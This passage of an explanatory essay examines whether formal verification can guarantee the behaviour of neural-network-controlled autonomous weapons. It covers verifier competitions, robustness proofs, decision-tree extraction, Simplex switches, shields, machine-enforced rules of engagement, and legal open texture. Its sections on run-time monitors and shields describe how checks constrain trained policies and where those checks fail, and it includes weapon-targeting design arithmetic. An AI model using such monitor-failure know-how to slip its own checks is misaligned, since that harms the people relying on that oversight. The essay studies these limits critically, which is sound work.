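y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three conditions is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds up the clause values, and the total equals the number of clauses only when every clause is true. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

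Checking an arbitrary set of written rules is as hard in the worst case as checking a neural network, because 3-SAT is itself a problem about yes-or-no conditions. This result therefore favours flowcharts less than it seems to. Written rules do have a practical advantage, because people tend to put each prohibition in one place. Training doesn't produce such an arrangement unless engineers impose it.

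### The verification competition of 2026

Software for verifying neural networks has improved greatly since Reluplex, and an annual competition measures the progress. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and thirteen tools entered in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

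The organisers gave the tools 116 seconds for each of the 186 tasks based on ACAS Xu. Three tools solved all of them, including the strong-turn property on which Reluplex had timed out.

The leading tools replace the crude ranges of the two-unit example with slanted lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applied to both units, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

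The inputs cancel, so the method finds the true maximum without splitting. In larger networks, the linear bounds usually leave a gap between the calculated maximum and the true one. The tool then splits a unit or a range of inputs and calculates new bounds for each part, repeating this until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Graphics processors handle many parts at once.

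The success rate of 94% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Almost a third of them come from one set of sentence-classification problems with networks of about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants), and the winner solved all of these. A deliberately simple entry, which searched once for counterexamples and attempted one proof without splitting, solved 46% of the main track. Konstantin Kaulen chose 60 tasks to span a range of difficulty, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to finish in 1,000 seconds. The best result was 38 of the 60, or 63%.

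A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every task in a set whose largest network has 37 million parameters, but only 80% of the tasks in an image set whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Another set used a network listed with 275 parameters, and the tools had to prove that a simulated quadrotor's controller was stable. Two tools solved all 80 tasks in that set, and the next best solved nine. The largest image network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but only 18 tasks used it.

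Verifiers are software and contain bugs. The competition organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none on record, although its developers built it in two months with an AI programming assistant. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users need not trust the verifier.

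### What a proof about images covers

The ACAS Xu properties can be written down because the network's inputs are physical quantities. "Intruder straight ahead and approaching" becomes a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of the aircraft's heading, and similar limits on the intruder's heading and the two speeds. A camera image consists of pixel values instead. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and nobody knows a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when the picture shows a person surrendering. With such a formula, the weapon would not need a trained network to recognise surrender.

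Most proofs about images therefore start from an example that a person has already labelled. They establish local robustness, which means that small changes to this example do not alter the network's answer. In symbols, a network N is robust at the image x within a distance δ if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ,

where i runs over all the pixel values. For the second box of the flowchart, engineers could take a photograph of a school bus and prove that no change of up to one brightness level in any pixel makes the network report a military target with confidence above 0.95. They would then have a proof about that photograph. The next school bus would need another one.

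These proofs become harder as δ grows. Katz and colleagues tried several values of δ on one of the ACAS Xu networks. At one test point, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. At another, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05.

Engineers can train image networks to make such proofs easier, but the networks become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way to sort small pictures into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels on a scale of 255, classified 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it classified 66.0% both correctly and robustly. A network of the same design, trained for changes of eight levels, was correct on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. A proof that covers about a third of the test pictures is a weak basis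 for an identification test in a weapon, and smoke, dusk or a different viewing angle alters a picture far more than a change of eight brightness levels does.

One set of tasks in the competition covers camera movements, which are closer to what happens in the field. The winner solved 99 of the 100 tasks in this set, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.

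Researchers can cover a wider range of inputs by putting a second network in front of the first. In another set of tasks, a trained image generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead, based on the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The tools have to prove that a recognition network estimates the distance correctly. The input is now five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so a property about distance can be stated again. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 tasks, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. A proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never draws fog.

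### Decisions that follow one another

Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern a single advisory, but safety depends on whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart. The system is a closed loop in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course, and its new position becomes part of the input for the next advisory. A proof covering 20 advisories from a network with 300 ReLUs involves 6,000 ReLUs, along with the equations of flight. Any imprecision in the bounds also carries over from one step to the next. If each step widened the range of possible positions by 10%, the range would be about 117 times as wide after 50 steps.

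Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop by working backwards from collisions to earlier states that could lead to them. They rounded the values that describe the two aircraft to keep the number of states manageable. Rounding can produce collisions that would not occur in the unrounded system, so whenever a proof failed, they refined the rounding and tried again. Eventually they found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide. The prototype had become the standard success story of network verification, but it could fail at its main task of preventing collisions.

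Engineers can prove that a system stays safe for an unlimited number of steps without following each one. They train an additional network, called a certificate, that marks some states as safe. The verifier must then prove that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that the controller's action in a marked state always leads to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 tasks of this kind, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The controlled systems had between two and six variables, and their equations of motion were given. A proof for a weapon near a road would also need equations for the movement of people on the road, which nobody has.

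Real projects tend to combine partial proofs with other evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables using sonar. Its engineers verified both the networks that interpret the sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop, and used simulation to check their models.

### Probabilistic guarantees for cameras

Engineers can measure how often a neural network misreads camera images and prove what follows from that error rate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this. One test case is a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley while a network estimates its position from images.

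The first step is to record how the network's estimates differ from the true positions. These records are used to calculate a range of error rates for each situation, for example 2% to 5%, instead of a single rate. The ranges go into a model of the whole system, which contains the real system's behaviour with a chosen level of confidence. A model checker then takes the worst values within all the ranges and calculates an upper limit β on the probability that the car breaks its safety requirement. This calculation uses only the vision network's measured errors, so the network's size does not matter.

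In the third step, the researchers account for distribution shift by using recordings from a new environment to calculate the probability 1 − γ that the ranges still hold there. They can then conclude, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. If β is 1% and γ is 40%, they can have only 60% confidence that the system is at least 99% likely to be safe in the new environment.

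This method is more transparent than a proof that assumes familiar conditions without stating it. However, it needs recordings from the new environment for which the true state of the scene is known. An armed force seldom has these for the place it is about to attack, and the enemy can change the scene after they are made. The method also assumes that engineers know how the controlled system moves in response to each action, which is reasonable for a car on a slope but much less so for a crowd that has just heard gunfire.

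### Rounding errors

Many proofs assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but computers round. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change a result. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Two processors that add the same unit's inputs in different orders can therefore produce slightly different values. If the exact maximum confidence is 0.9499999, a proven limit of 0.95 could be exceeded on the actual weapon.

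The verifiers also use rounded arithmetic. Reluplex did so because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error at intervals and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

The competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier rounds allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the classification of such borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

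Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stricter limit. If they can show that rounding never changes the confidence by more than 0.0001, then proving that the exact value stays below 0.9499 is enough to guarantee that the computed value stays below 0.95. They have to recalculate the bound on rounding error when the weapon gets a new processor.

### Turning a network into a tree

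Engineers can avoid verifying the network by training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate it. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests, like "is the distance below 400 metres?", in which each path ends in an action. The tree is still a learned policy because a training algorithm chose its tests, even though it looks like a rule-based one.

The best-known method is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They first train a network by trial and error, then record the action it chooses in each situation and fit a decision tree to these records. The tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that the network never encountered. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to the enlarged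 set of records. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward, as estimated by the network.

A decision tree is much easier to check than a neural network. A tree with 1,000 endpoints has 1,000 cases, each defined by a short list of simple comparisons, whereas a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of the video game Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. In these small problems, the trees performed as well as the networks they were trained to imitate.

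Other policies may not translate as well into a decision tree. Suppose the correct action depends on whether x₁ is larger than x₂, with both between 0 and 1. A network can compare the two directly, but an ordinary tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed number, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. With ten steps, even the best staircase gives the wrong action for 2.5% of the possible inputs. A hundred steps reduce this to 0.25% but require ten times as many cases. With more variables, the number of steps can grow very quickly, and a tree large enough to match the network may be too large for anyone to read.

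The proof applies only to the tree, so the weapon has to use the tree rather than the network it came from. The tree also needs inputs with a meaning, such as the position of the ball in Pong. A weapon with a camera would still need a trained network to supply them.

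## What a rule-based check on a trained policy adds

Engineers can leave a trained network unverified and still guarantee something about the weapon, if a small hand-written program inspects every action before the weapon carries it out. The network proposes an action, and this run-time check permits it, blocks it or replaces it with another. With C for the check, the guarantee has the form

∀x ∈ X, ∀a: A(x) ⇒ φ(x, C(x, a)).

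Here a is any action the network might propose, so the proof does not depend on the network. It stays valid if engineers retrain the network or replace it with a larger one. The ethical governor had the same structure, although it supervised hand-written software.

### A verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to whole controllers. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A simpler, verified controller can keep the machine safe when starting from any state in a certain set. A switch monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simpler controller before the machine leaves that set.

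The switch that hands control from a trained network to a backup controller has to act early. Suppose the network flies an armed drone that must not cross a border. The drone's top speed is 20 metres a second and the backup controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the switch checks the position twice a second, the drone can cover another 10 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at least 60 metres from the border. If a tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs 100 metres to stop and crosses the border, even though neither the switch nor the backup controller has a bug.

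Backup behaviour can be simple. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land. The report also describes monitors that observe without intervening. One checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse, and others detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced into the robotic arm for catching space debris. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that trained policies have flown, has safety limits that can take control from those policies.

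### Shields that plan ahead

A shield is a run-time check that a computer derives from a specification and a rough model of the surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for policies that learn by trial and error. They illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must not overflow or run dry. The inflow is at most 2 litres a second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

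A check that closed the valve at 99 litres could act too late, because the valve might have opened only a second earlier. The shield instead forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add up to six litres, enough to fill the tank from 94.

To find such limits, the computer solves a game between the system and its environment. In each turn, the environment produces an observation l and the system responds with an action a, which together move the game from state g to state δ(g, l, a). The computer begins with W₀, the set of states in which no rule has been broken, and repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force the system out:

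Wₖ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wₖ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wₖ}.

When no more states drop out, the remaining set W contains exactly the states from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in W. The game for the tank has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second. The build time depends on the rules and the model, but not on the size of the network the shield checks.

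Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, however badly the learner performs, a shielded system never breaks its specification and the shield always leaves at least one action permitted. The proof assumes that the model includes everything the environment can do, that the shield's observations are correct, and that the system starts in a safe state. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and all observations so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards.

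If the environment does something outside the model, the game counts this as a win for the system, since no proof based on the model could cover it. A shield built exactly this way then permits every action from that point on. In the tank, a faulty pump that delivers more than 2 litres a second could cause this. A weapon's designers would instead want the shield to block firing whenever an observation contradicts the model, and they would have to add that rule themselves.

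In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved about 23 pixels forward while making a right-angle turn. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and the computer built the shield in two seconds. With the shield, the car learned faster and never crashed, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. This is strong evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, which is easy to arrange in a simulation with fixed walls and exact positions.

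A policy trained behind a shield may come to depend on it. In one version of the method, when the learner proposes an unsafe action, the shield carries out a safe one instead and the learner receives the reward for the safe action. Training therefore does not discourage unsafe proposals. If a damaged circuit or a hurried operator later disables the shield, the policy may be more dangerous than one trained on the consequences of its own unsafe actions.

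Building the model is much of the work, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates it automatically from a simulated grid world. In one test, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, where an action can have an unintended result. The tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the shield uses a threshold to decide which risks to allow. In another test, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield assumes the adversary's worst possible behaviour so that the agent can learn its task instead of learning how to escape. The tool can generate these models because the simulator already contains every rule of its small world, but no such program exists for a village in a war zone.

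### The five boxes as a run-time check

The designers of the area-defence weapon could let a trained policy aim the gun and propose when to fire, and use the five boxes as the check. They might also add a time limit, after which the weapon may no longer fire. The proof that the weapon fires only when all the tests pass would then hold for any trained policy, but the tests differ greatly in what they measure:

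| Condition | What the check uses | A likely cause of error |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the zone | Position and distance measurements | Jammed or false navigation signals |
| Within the time limit | A clock | A false time signal |
| Military target | The recognition network's output | An unfamiliar vehicle |
| Not friendly | A reply from the object's transmitter | A broken or jammed transmitter |
| No protected site nearby | The measured position and a map | A hospital missing from the map |
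| Not surrendering | The camera image | Smoke, distance or an unfamiliar gesture |

Position and time are physical quantities, and engineers know a good deal about how their measurements go wrong. Jamming drowns out a satellite-navigation signal, so the receiver reports no position and the check can block the weapon from firing. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, which is more dangerous because the receiver reports a plausible but wrong position.

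A mobile weapon can compare its satellite position with one from an inertial sensor, which calculates position from the weapon's movements without an outside signal. Suppose the inertial position is never off by more than 20 metres during a short mission, and the check blocks firing whenever the two positions differ by more than 20 metres. A false signal that escapes detection can then shift the reported position at most 40 metres from the true one. If the designers shrink the permitted zone by 40 metres on every side, they keep their guarantee about where the weapon is when it fires.

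No comparable instrument measures whether somebody is a civilian. Even if everyone agreed on what "civilian" meant in a given case, the check would have to rely on camera images, intercepted signals or similar evidence, which the trained policy also uses in most designs. If the policy and the check both read the output of one recognition network, and that network labels a civilian lorry as a military vehicle, neither will catch the error.

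As with the flowchart's own tests, the check gives less protection when its errors and the policy's have a common cause. Suppose the policy wrongly proposes to fire at 2% of the civilian vehicles it meets. A check that has its own independent sensor and misses 5% of these errors reduces wrongful attacks to 0.1% of those vehicles. If the check uses the same recognition network as the policy, the rate can stay at 2%, however carefully engineers have verified the rules.

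Another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues shows what an independent source of information contributes. A network played *Seaquest*, a video game about a submarine, using only the pictures on the screen. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen but no rescued divers on board. It enforced both rules without a violation. The shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator's memory, so it did not have to interpret the pictures. A shield on a weapon could not look up whether a person is a civilian in this way.

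### Why a block is easier to guarantee than a correct shot

A run-time check can enforce a limit on firing with a single test. It can guarantee that the weapon never fires outside its zone by blocking fire whenever Z is false, whatever else is true of the object. To guarantee that every shot is correct, it would have to test every condition for a correct shot, including any that the designers forgot. If they leave out the surrender test, the guarantee about the zone still holds, but the weapon may shoot people who have surrendered.

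The area-defence weapon can also stay within these limits at almost every moment by not firing. The water tank has no such neutral action, because opening the valve can flood it and closing the valve can empty it. Its shield therefore has to plan ahead.

A weapon that has released a missile it cannot call back is in the same position as the tank. Suppose the missile takes eight seconds to arrive and the target vehicle moves at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The vehicle can travel 133 metres in that time, so to keep the impact more than 300 metres from a hospital, the check must require the vehicle to be more than 433 metres from the hospital at release. If the check allows for vehicles that reach 150 kilometres an hour, the required distance rises to 633 metres, which may rule out strikes in most of a town.

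A check that blocks or delays a shot can itself cause deaths. Suppose a ship's automatic gun has a range of 1,500 metres and a missile approaches at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit the ship five seconds after it comes into range. If the check takes two seconds to confirm the target, the gun has three left to stop it. Blocking shots when the evidence is incomplete may protect an airliner, but it may also let a missile sink the ship.

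The designers could write two rules for this gun: never fire at an object that may be a civilian aircraft, and always fire at an incoming missile within five seconds. "Eventually fire" would be a liveness property, but the deadline makes it a safety property, because a violation is certain once five seconds have passed. A shield can therefore enforce the rule, and would have to fire even when the trained policy proposed to wait. If a radar track fits both an airliner and a missile, no action satisfies both rules. Calculating W reveals this conflict before the weapon enters service if the model includes such a track, but it doesn't determine which rule should take priority.

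### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they define a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the simple case of the water tank, the limits on its flows are the world model, the rules about its level and valve are the specification, and the program that solves the game is the verifier.

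They argue that AI systems as important as critical infrastructure should meet standards at least as strict as those society already imposes on that infrastructure. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe before anyone relied on it. For a weapon, this would shift the burden of proof to developers from critics, who commonly have to find a situation in which the weapon fails.

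The strongest objection is that the world model for an autonomous weapon would have to cover how blasts damage buildings, how people move, and what an enemy who has studied the weapon's rules does. Nobody has equations for how people move, and even perfect equations would start from incomplete data because the attacker seldom knows who is inside a building. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges in verifying autonomous systems.

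Defenders of the approach can answer that a model can be useful without being exact. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and their framework allows the world model to represent its own uncertainty. They consider it plausible that research could make such guarantees feasible while keeping the systems competitive with AI that has none. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding, their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because nobody can determine which actions are safe in a situation without some account of what those actions do.

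Cautious assumptions work well for physical limits but less well for the identity and intentions of people. For example, designers can assume that no vehicle exceeds 150 kilometres an hour, and the guarantee then covers every vehicle within that limit without predicting where any of them will go. The equally cautious assumption about people is that anyone might be a civilian, which means a weapon used against people can never fire. To let it fire, the designers have to replace that assumption with a probability, so they again need reliable measurements of how often perception fails where the weapon will operate.

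### Rules of engagement as machine-enforced clauses

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose turning military orders into run-time checks. Planners would write the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan as legal documents with machine-readable clauses. A component called the legal interlock would compare each proposed act with these clauses and allow it, deny it or refer it to a named person. The clauses would authorise the weapon to act only in a set area, during a set period and against permitted classes of target. A chip in the weapon would enforce these limits without a radio link. For selected kinds of engagement, the commander and a legal officer would each have to approve through a separate interlock.

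Some clauses are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same verdict. After an attack, an investigator could therefore replay the decision and confirm which clause permitted it. Blycha and colleagues consider thresholds, boundaries and expiry times suitable for such clauses. They leave standards that depend on context, such as reasonableness, in ordinary language, and the document names a person, an AI model or a combination of the two to evaluate them.

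A drafter may attach a deterministic clause to a duty written in ordinary language without trying to express the duty's full meaning. In one example, an AI agent must act "as a good agent", and the attached clause requires it to call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy. The agent could make every call on time and still be a bad agent in every other respect. Similarly, a commander could attach the 300-metre rule to the duty to spare civilians. The chip would enforce the distance, but the clause would not protect a crowded bus far from any hospital. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses do not constrain anything they omit.

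The proposal is detailed, but it is still only a design. Its worked military example is a fictional, unarmed rescue drone that flies through mountains with four clauses on board and two on a remote system. The example includes no measurements. Blycha and colleagues say the architecture prevents certain failures "by construction", but they describe these statements as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks. Simulations of how much harm the architecture prevents are under way, but neither the results nor the delay each check would add has been published. That delay could determine whether the design is usable for a gun that has five seconds to fire.

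They also leave the judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, whom a weapon cannot consult once it has lost contact. If a clause refers a doubtful target to an officer and the enemy is jamming the link, the weapon must either hold fire or rely on an onboard evaluator, which has only the weapon's own sensors. The interlock could also refuse data whose origin or integrity it cannot verify. That would stop a forged image, but not a genuine one in which a farmer's lorry looks like a missile launcher.

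## Why written rules leave combat decisions unspecified

Blycha and colleagues left distinction and proportionality to a commander and a legal officer because fixed clauses could not express them. The five-box flowchart has the same problem. It prescribes an action for all 32 combinations of its tests for zone, military target, friendly forces, protected sites and surrender, but covering every combination does not guarantee that the action suits the situation.

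### Five hard cases

Suppose an enemy soldier lies in the zone, barely conscious, with his hand still around his rifle. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The recognition system correctly reports an armed enemy soldier, the other four tests also pass, and the weapon fires. The error is in the second box, which checks whether the man is an armed enemy soldier but not whether he is incapacitated. Designers could add a box for "not incapacitated", but a sniper also lies still with a rifle, and a wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. If the new box blocks fire on anyone who has been motionless for a minute, the weapon will also hold fire on the sniper.

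A rule can include a check for surrender, but people signal surrender in many ways. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloth at an American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns, and the sailors watching the video understood that they were surrendering. A man with a broken arm might instead lay down his rifle and kneel. If the check recognises only white flags and two raised hands, it will miss his surrender. Adding more gestures would help him, but soldiers also kneel to aim and raise an arm to throw a grenade, so the weapon would also spare more people who are not surrendering.

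The third case is a farmer who fires a mortar at the base in the morning and is back in his field by noon. Under Protocol I, civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so the right action depends on both what the farmer did earlier and what he is doing now. The second box may miss an attacker between two shots if it uses only the current image, but may kill a farmer who has stopped fighting if it stores the label "hostile". Giving the label an expiry time would partly fix this, but someone has to choose the time. The ICRC's 2009 guidance counts travel to and from an attack as part of the attack, and treats a person with a continuous fighting role in an armed group as a target even between attacks. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* denies protection between attacks to civilians who fight repeatedly. Two allies that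 interpret the rule differently could therefore need different expiry times for the same weapon.

When gunmen fire at the base from a hospital, the fourth box makes the weapon hold its fire, although the law may permit a response. Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital can lose its protection if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy, but normally only after they ignore a warning that gave them reasonable time to comply. An exception for sites from which someone is shooting would therefore need a way to issue the warning and a test of whether the gunmen had obeyed it. It would also have to distinguish an attack from guards defending their patients, which does not end the protection. Even if the hospital lost its protection, the patients would still count in the judgement of proportionality. Designers may reasonably leave the box as it is and accept that an enemy can use a hospital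 to avoid return fire.

An ambulance that carries ammunition raises similar questions, but the ammunition is out of sight. If the recognition system labels the vehicle as medical, the second box stops the attack whatever is inside. If it labels an armoured ambulance as a troop carrier, the weapon may fire at one full of patients. The fourth box does not help, because its map lists only fixed sites. A new box for "carries ammunition" would need information from an informant or a search, because cameras cannot see inside the vehicle. Finding ammunition would not by itself show that the ambulance had lost its protection, because the Conventions let medical units keep small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded until they can hand them over.

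### Different situations with the same answers

These failures have a common form. Let b(s) be the five yes-or-no answers in a situation s. The flowchart is a function f of those answers, so its action is f(b(s)). Suppose two situations produce the same answers but the weapon ought to fire in only one of them:

b(s) = b(s′), therefore f(b(s)) = f(b(s′)).

The weapon must then be wrong in one of the two cases, whatever f is. The wounded soldier and an able-bodied one are such a pair. A model checker that works with the five answers cannot find this error, because the two men are identical in its model.

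Designers can add predicates to separate cases that the existing ones do not distinguish. The five cases call for at least six more: whether a person is incapacitated, whether they are committing a hostile act, whether they have recently fought, whether someone is shooting from a protected site, whether a warning has gone unheeded, and whether a vehicle carries ammunition. With eleven predicates, the table has 2¹¹ = 2,048 rows instead of 32, and someone has to choose the right action for each. Designers can also make the weapon hold fire in every row that might contain a protected person. This rule is logically consistent but may leave few rows in which the weapon can fire.

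A formal specification usually determines the action in far fewer rows than a full table does, which is called underspecification. For example, the requirement never to fire near a protected site determines the action in 16 of the original 32 rows. Each of the other 16 can be "fire" or "hold fire", so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different flowcharts satisfy the requirement, including one that fires at friendly forces and at people who are surrendering.

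### Open texture

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why general rules leave such gaps. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but whether it covers roller skates or a toy car is debatable. A general term like "vehicle" has a core of settled cases and a margin where its meaning does not determine the answer. Hart called this feature open texture.

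In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traced this to two limits on people who make rules. They cannot know every combination of facts that will arise, and they have not settled their aims for combinations they have not considered. When the toy car arrives, someone has to choose between children's pleasure and quiet in the park, because the rule-maker never did. Hart added that people could provide for every case in advance if the world had only a finite number of features and all were known. The 32-row table describes such a world, so its completeness can mislead.

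"Surrendering" also has a core and a margin. A man who walks forward unarmed with his hands up is in the core, while a tank crew that turns its gun to the rear and keeps driving is in the margin. Better cameras would show where the gun points, but not whether turning it to the rear and driving on counts as a clear expression of an intention to surrender.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, objected in 1958 that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. He imagined a working military truck mounted in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the ban on vehicles may not have been meant to exclude it. If Fuller is right, designers cannot avoid the problem by writing rules only for clear cases, because a case may look clear until they consider the rule's purpose. The wounded soldier is such a case, since nobody doubts that he is an armed enemy.

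### Exceptions without end

Computer scientists met a related difficulty when they tried to program common sense. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, named it the qualification problem in the 1970s. A rule such as "a person can cross the river in a rowing boat" holds only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, and the boat does not leak. Someone can always think of another condition. The problem arises even when every term is clear, so it is distinct from open texture, which concerns what a term means.

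McCarthy's remedy was to reason by default. In simplified form, a default rule for a weapon would be

enemy(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) → may_attack(x),

with a list of circumstances that make x abnormal, such as surrender or incapacity. The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it can derive the contrary. This works well for boats, because a traveller who discovers a leak can turn back. In a weapon it resolves every exception that nobody listed in favour of an attack, like the closed-world assumption in the ethical governor. The opposite default, which forbids an attack until the weapon has shown that nothing is abnormal, would require it to rule out an endless list.

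### Schieman's three demands

In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, bases an argument about weapons on these general difficulties. He identifies three requirements for following the law of war.

He begins with the differences among rules. A computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" names an exact condition and an exact act. A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" governs countless situations without describing any of them. Laws range between these extremes, and some forbid or require an act while others only permit it. The law permits but does not require an attack that meets its conditions, so a soldier may let a lawful target go. The five-box flowchart fires whenever its conditions are met, which turns the permission into a command. The governor avoided this by requiring a separate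 obligation, which people had to write for each mission.

Schieman uses the term "semantic variation" for the dependence of rules on imprecise words. Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that the strictness of this rule depends on how high the standard of reasonableness is. Research on ordinary usage ties "reasonable" to social norms, which differ between communities. A programmer who replaces the word with a number therefore decides most of what the rule requires.

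The third demand, global reasoning, arises because rules seldom apply one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". A US Army manual of 1956 interprets this as a ban on assassination, which a reader could hardly infer from the sentence alone. Schieman also describes counter-insurgency operations in which the rules of engagement let soldiers attack vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care but carried no protective emblem. Fighters had used similar vehicles to recover weapons, yet attacking one could defeat the purpose of the law that protects ambulances. Tools such as LEGOS-SLEEC can find conflicts between written rules, but someone still has to decide which rule should take priority.

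Schieman's argument supports the conclusion that coding a list of rules correctly does not by itself make a machine able to follow the law. He does not claim that machines can never meet these demands. People meet them, so they are possible in principle.

### Weighing deaths against advantage

Proportionality is harder to write down than any of the boxes. Suppose H is the expected number of civilian casualties and M the anticipated military advantage. A program could permit an attack if

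H ≤ k × M,

where k is the number of casualties that one unit of advantage can justify. No treaty defines the unit or gives a value for k. If the destruction of a mortar counts as two units and the attack would probably harm three civilians, the program forbids it at k = 1 and permits it at k = 2. M also changes with the wider operation, since a bridge may be vital before an enemy column crosses it and almost worthless afterwards.

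Experts would not agree on how to weigh military advantage against civilian injury. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would assign the same relative values to the two.

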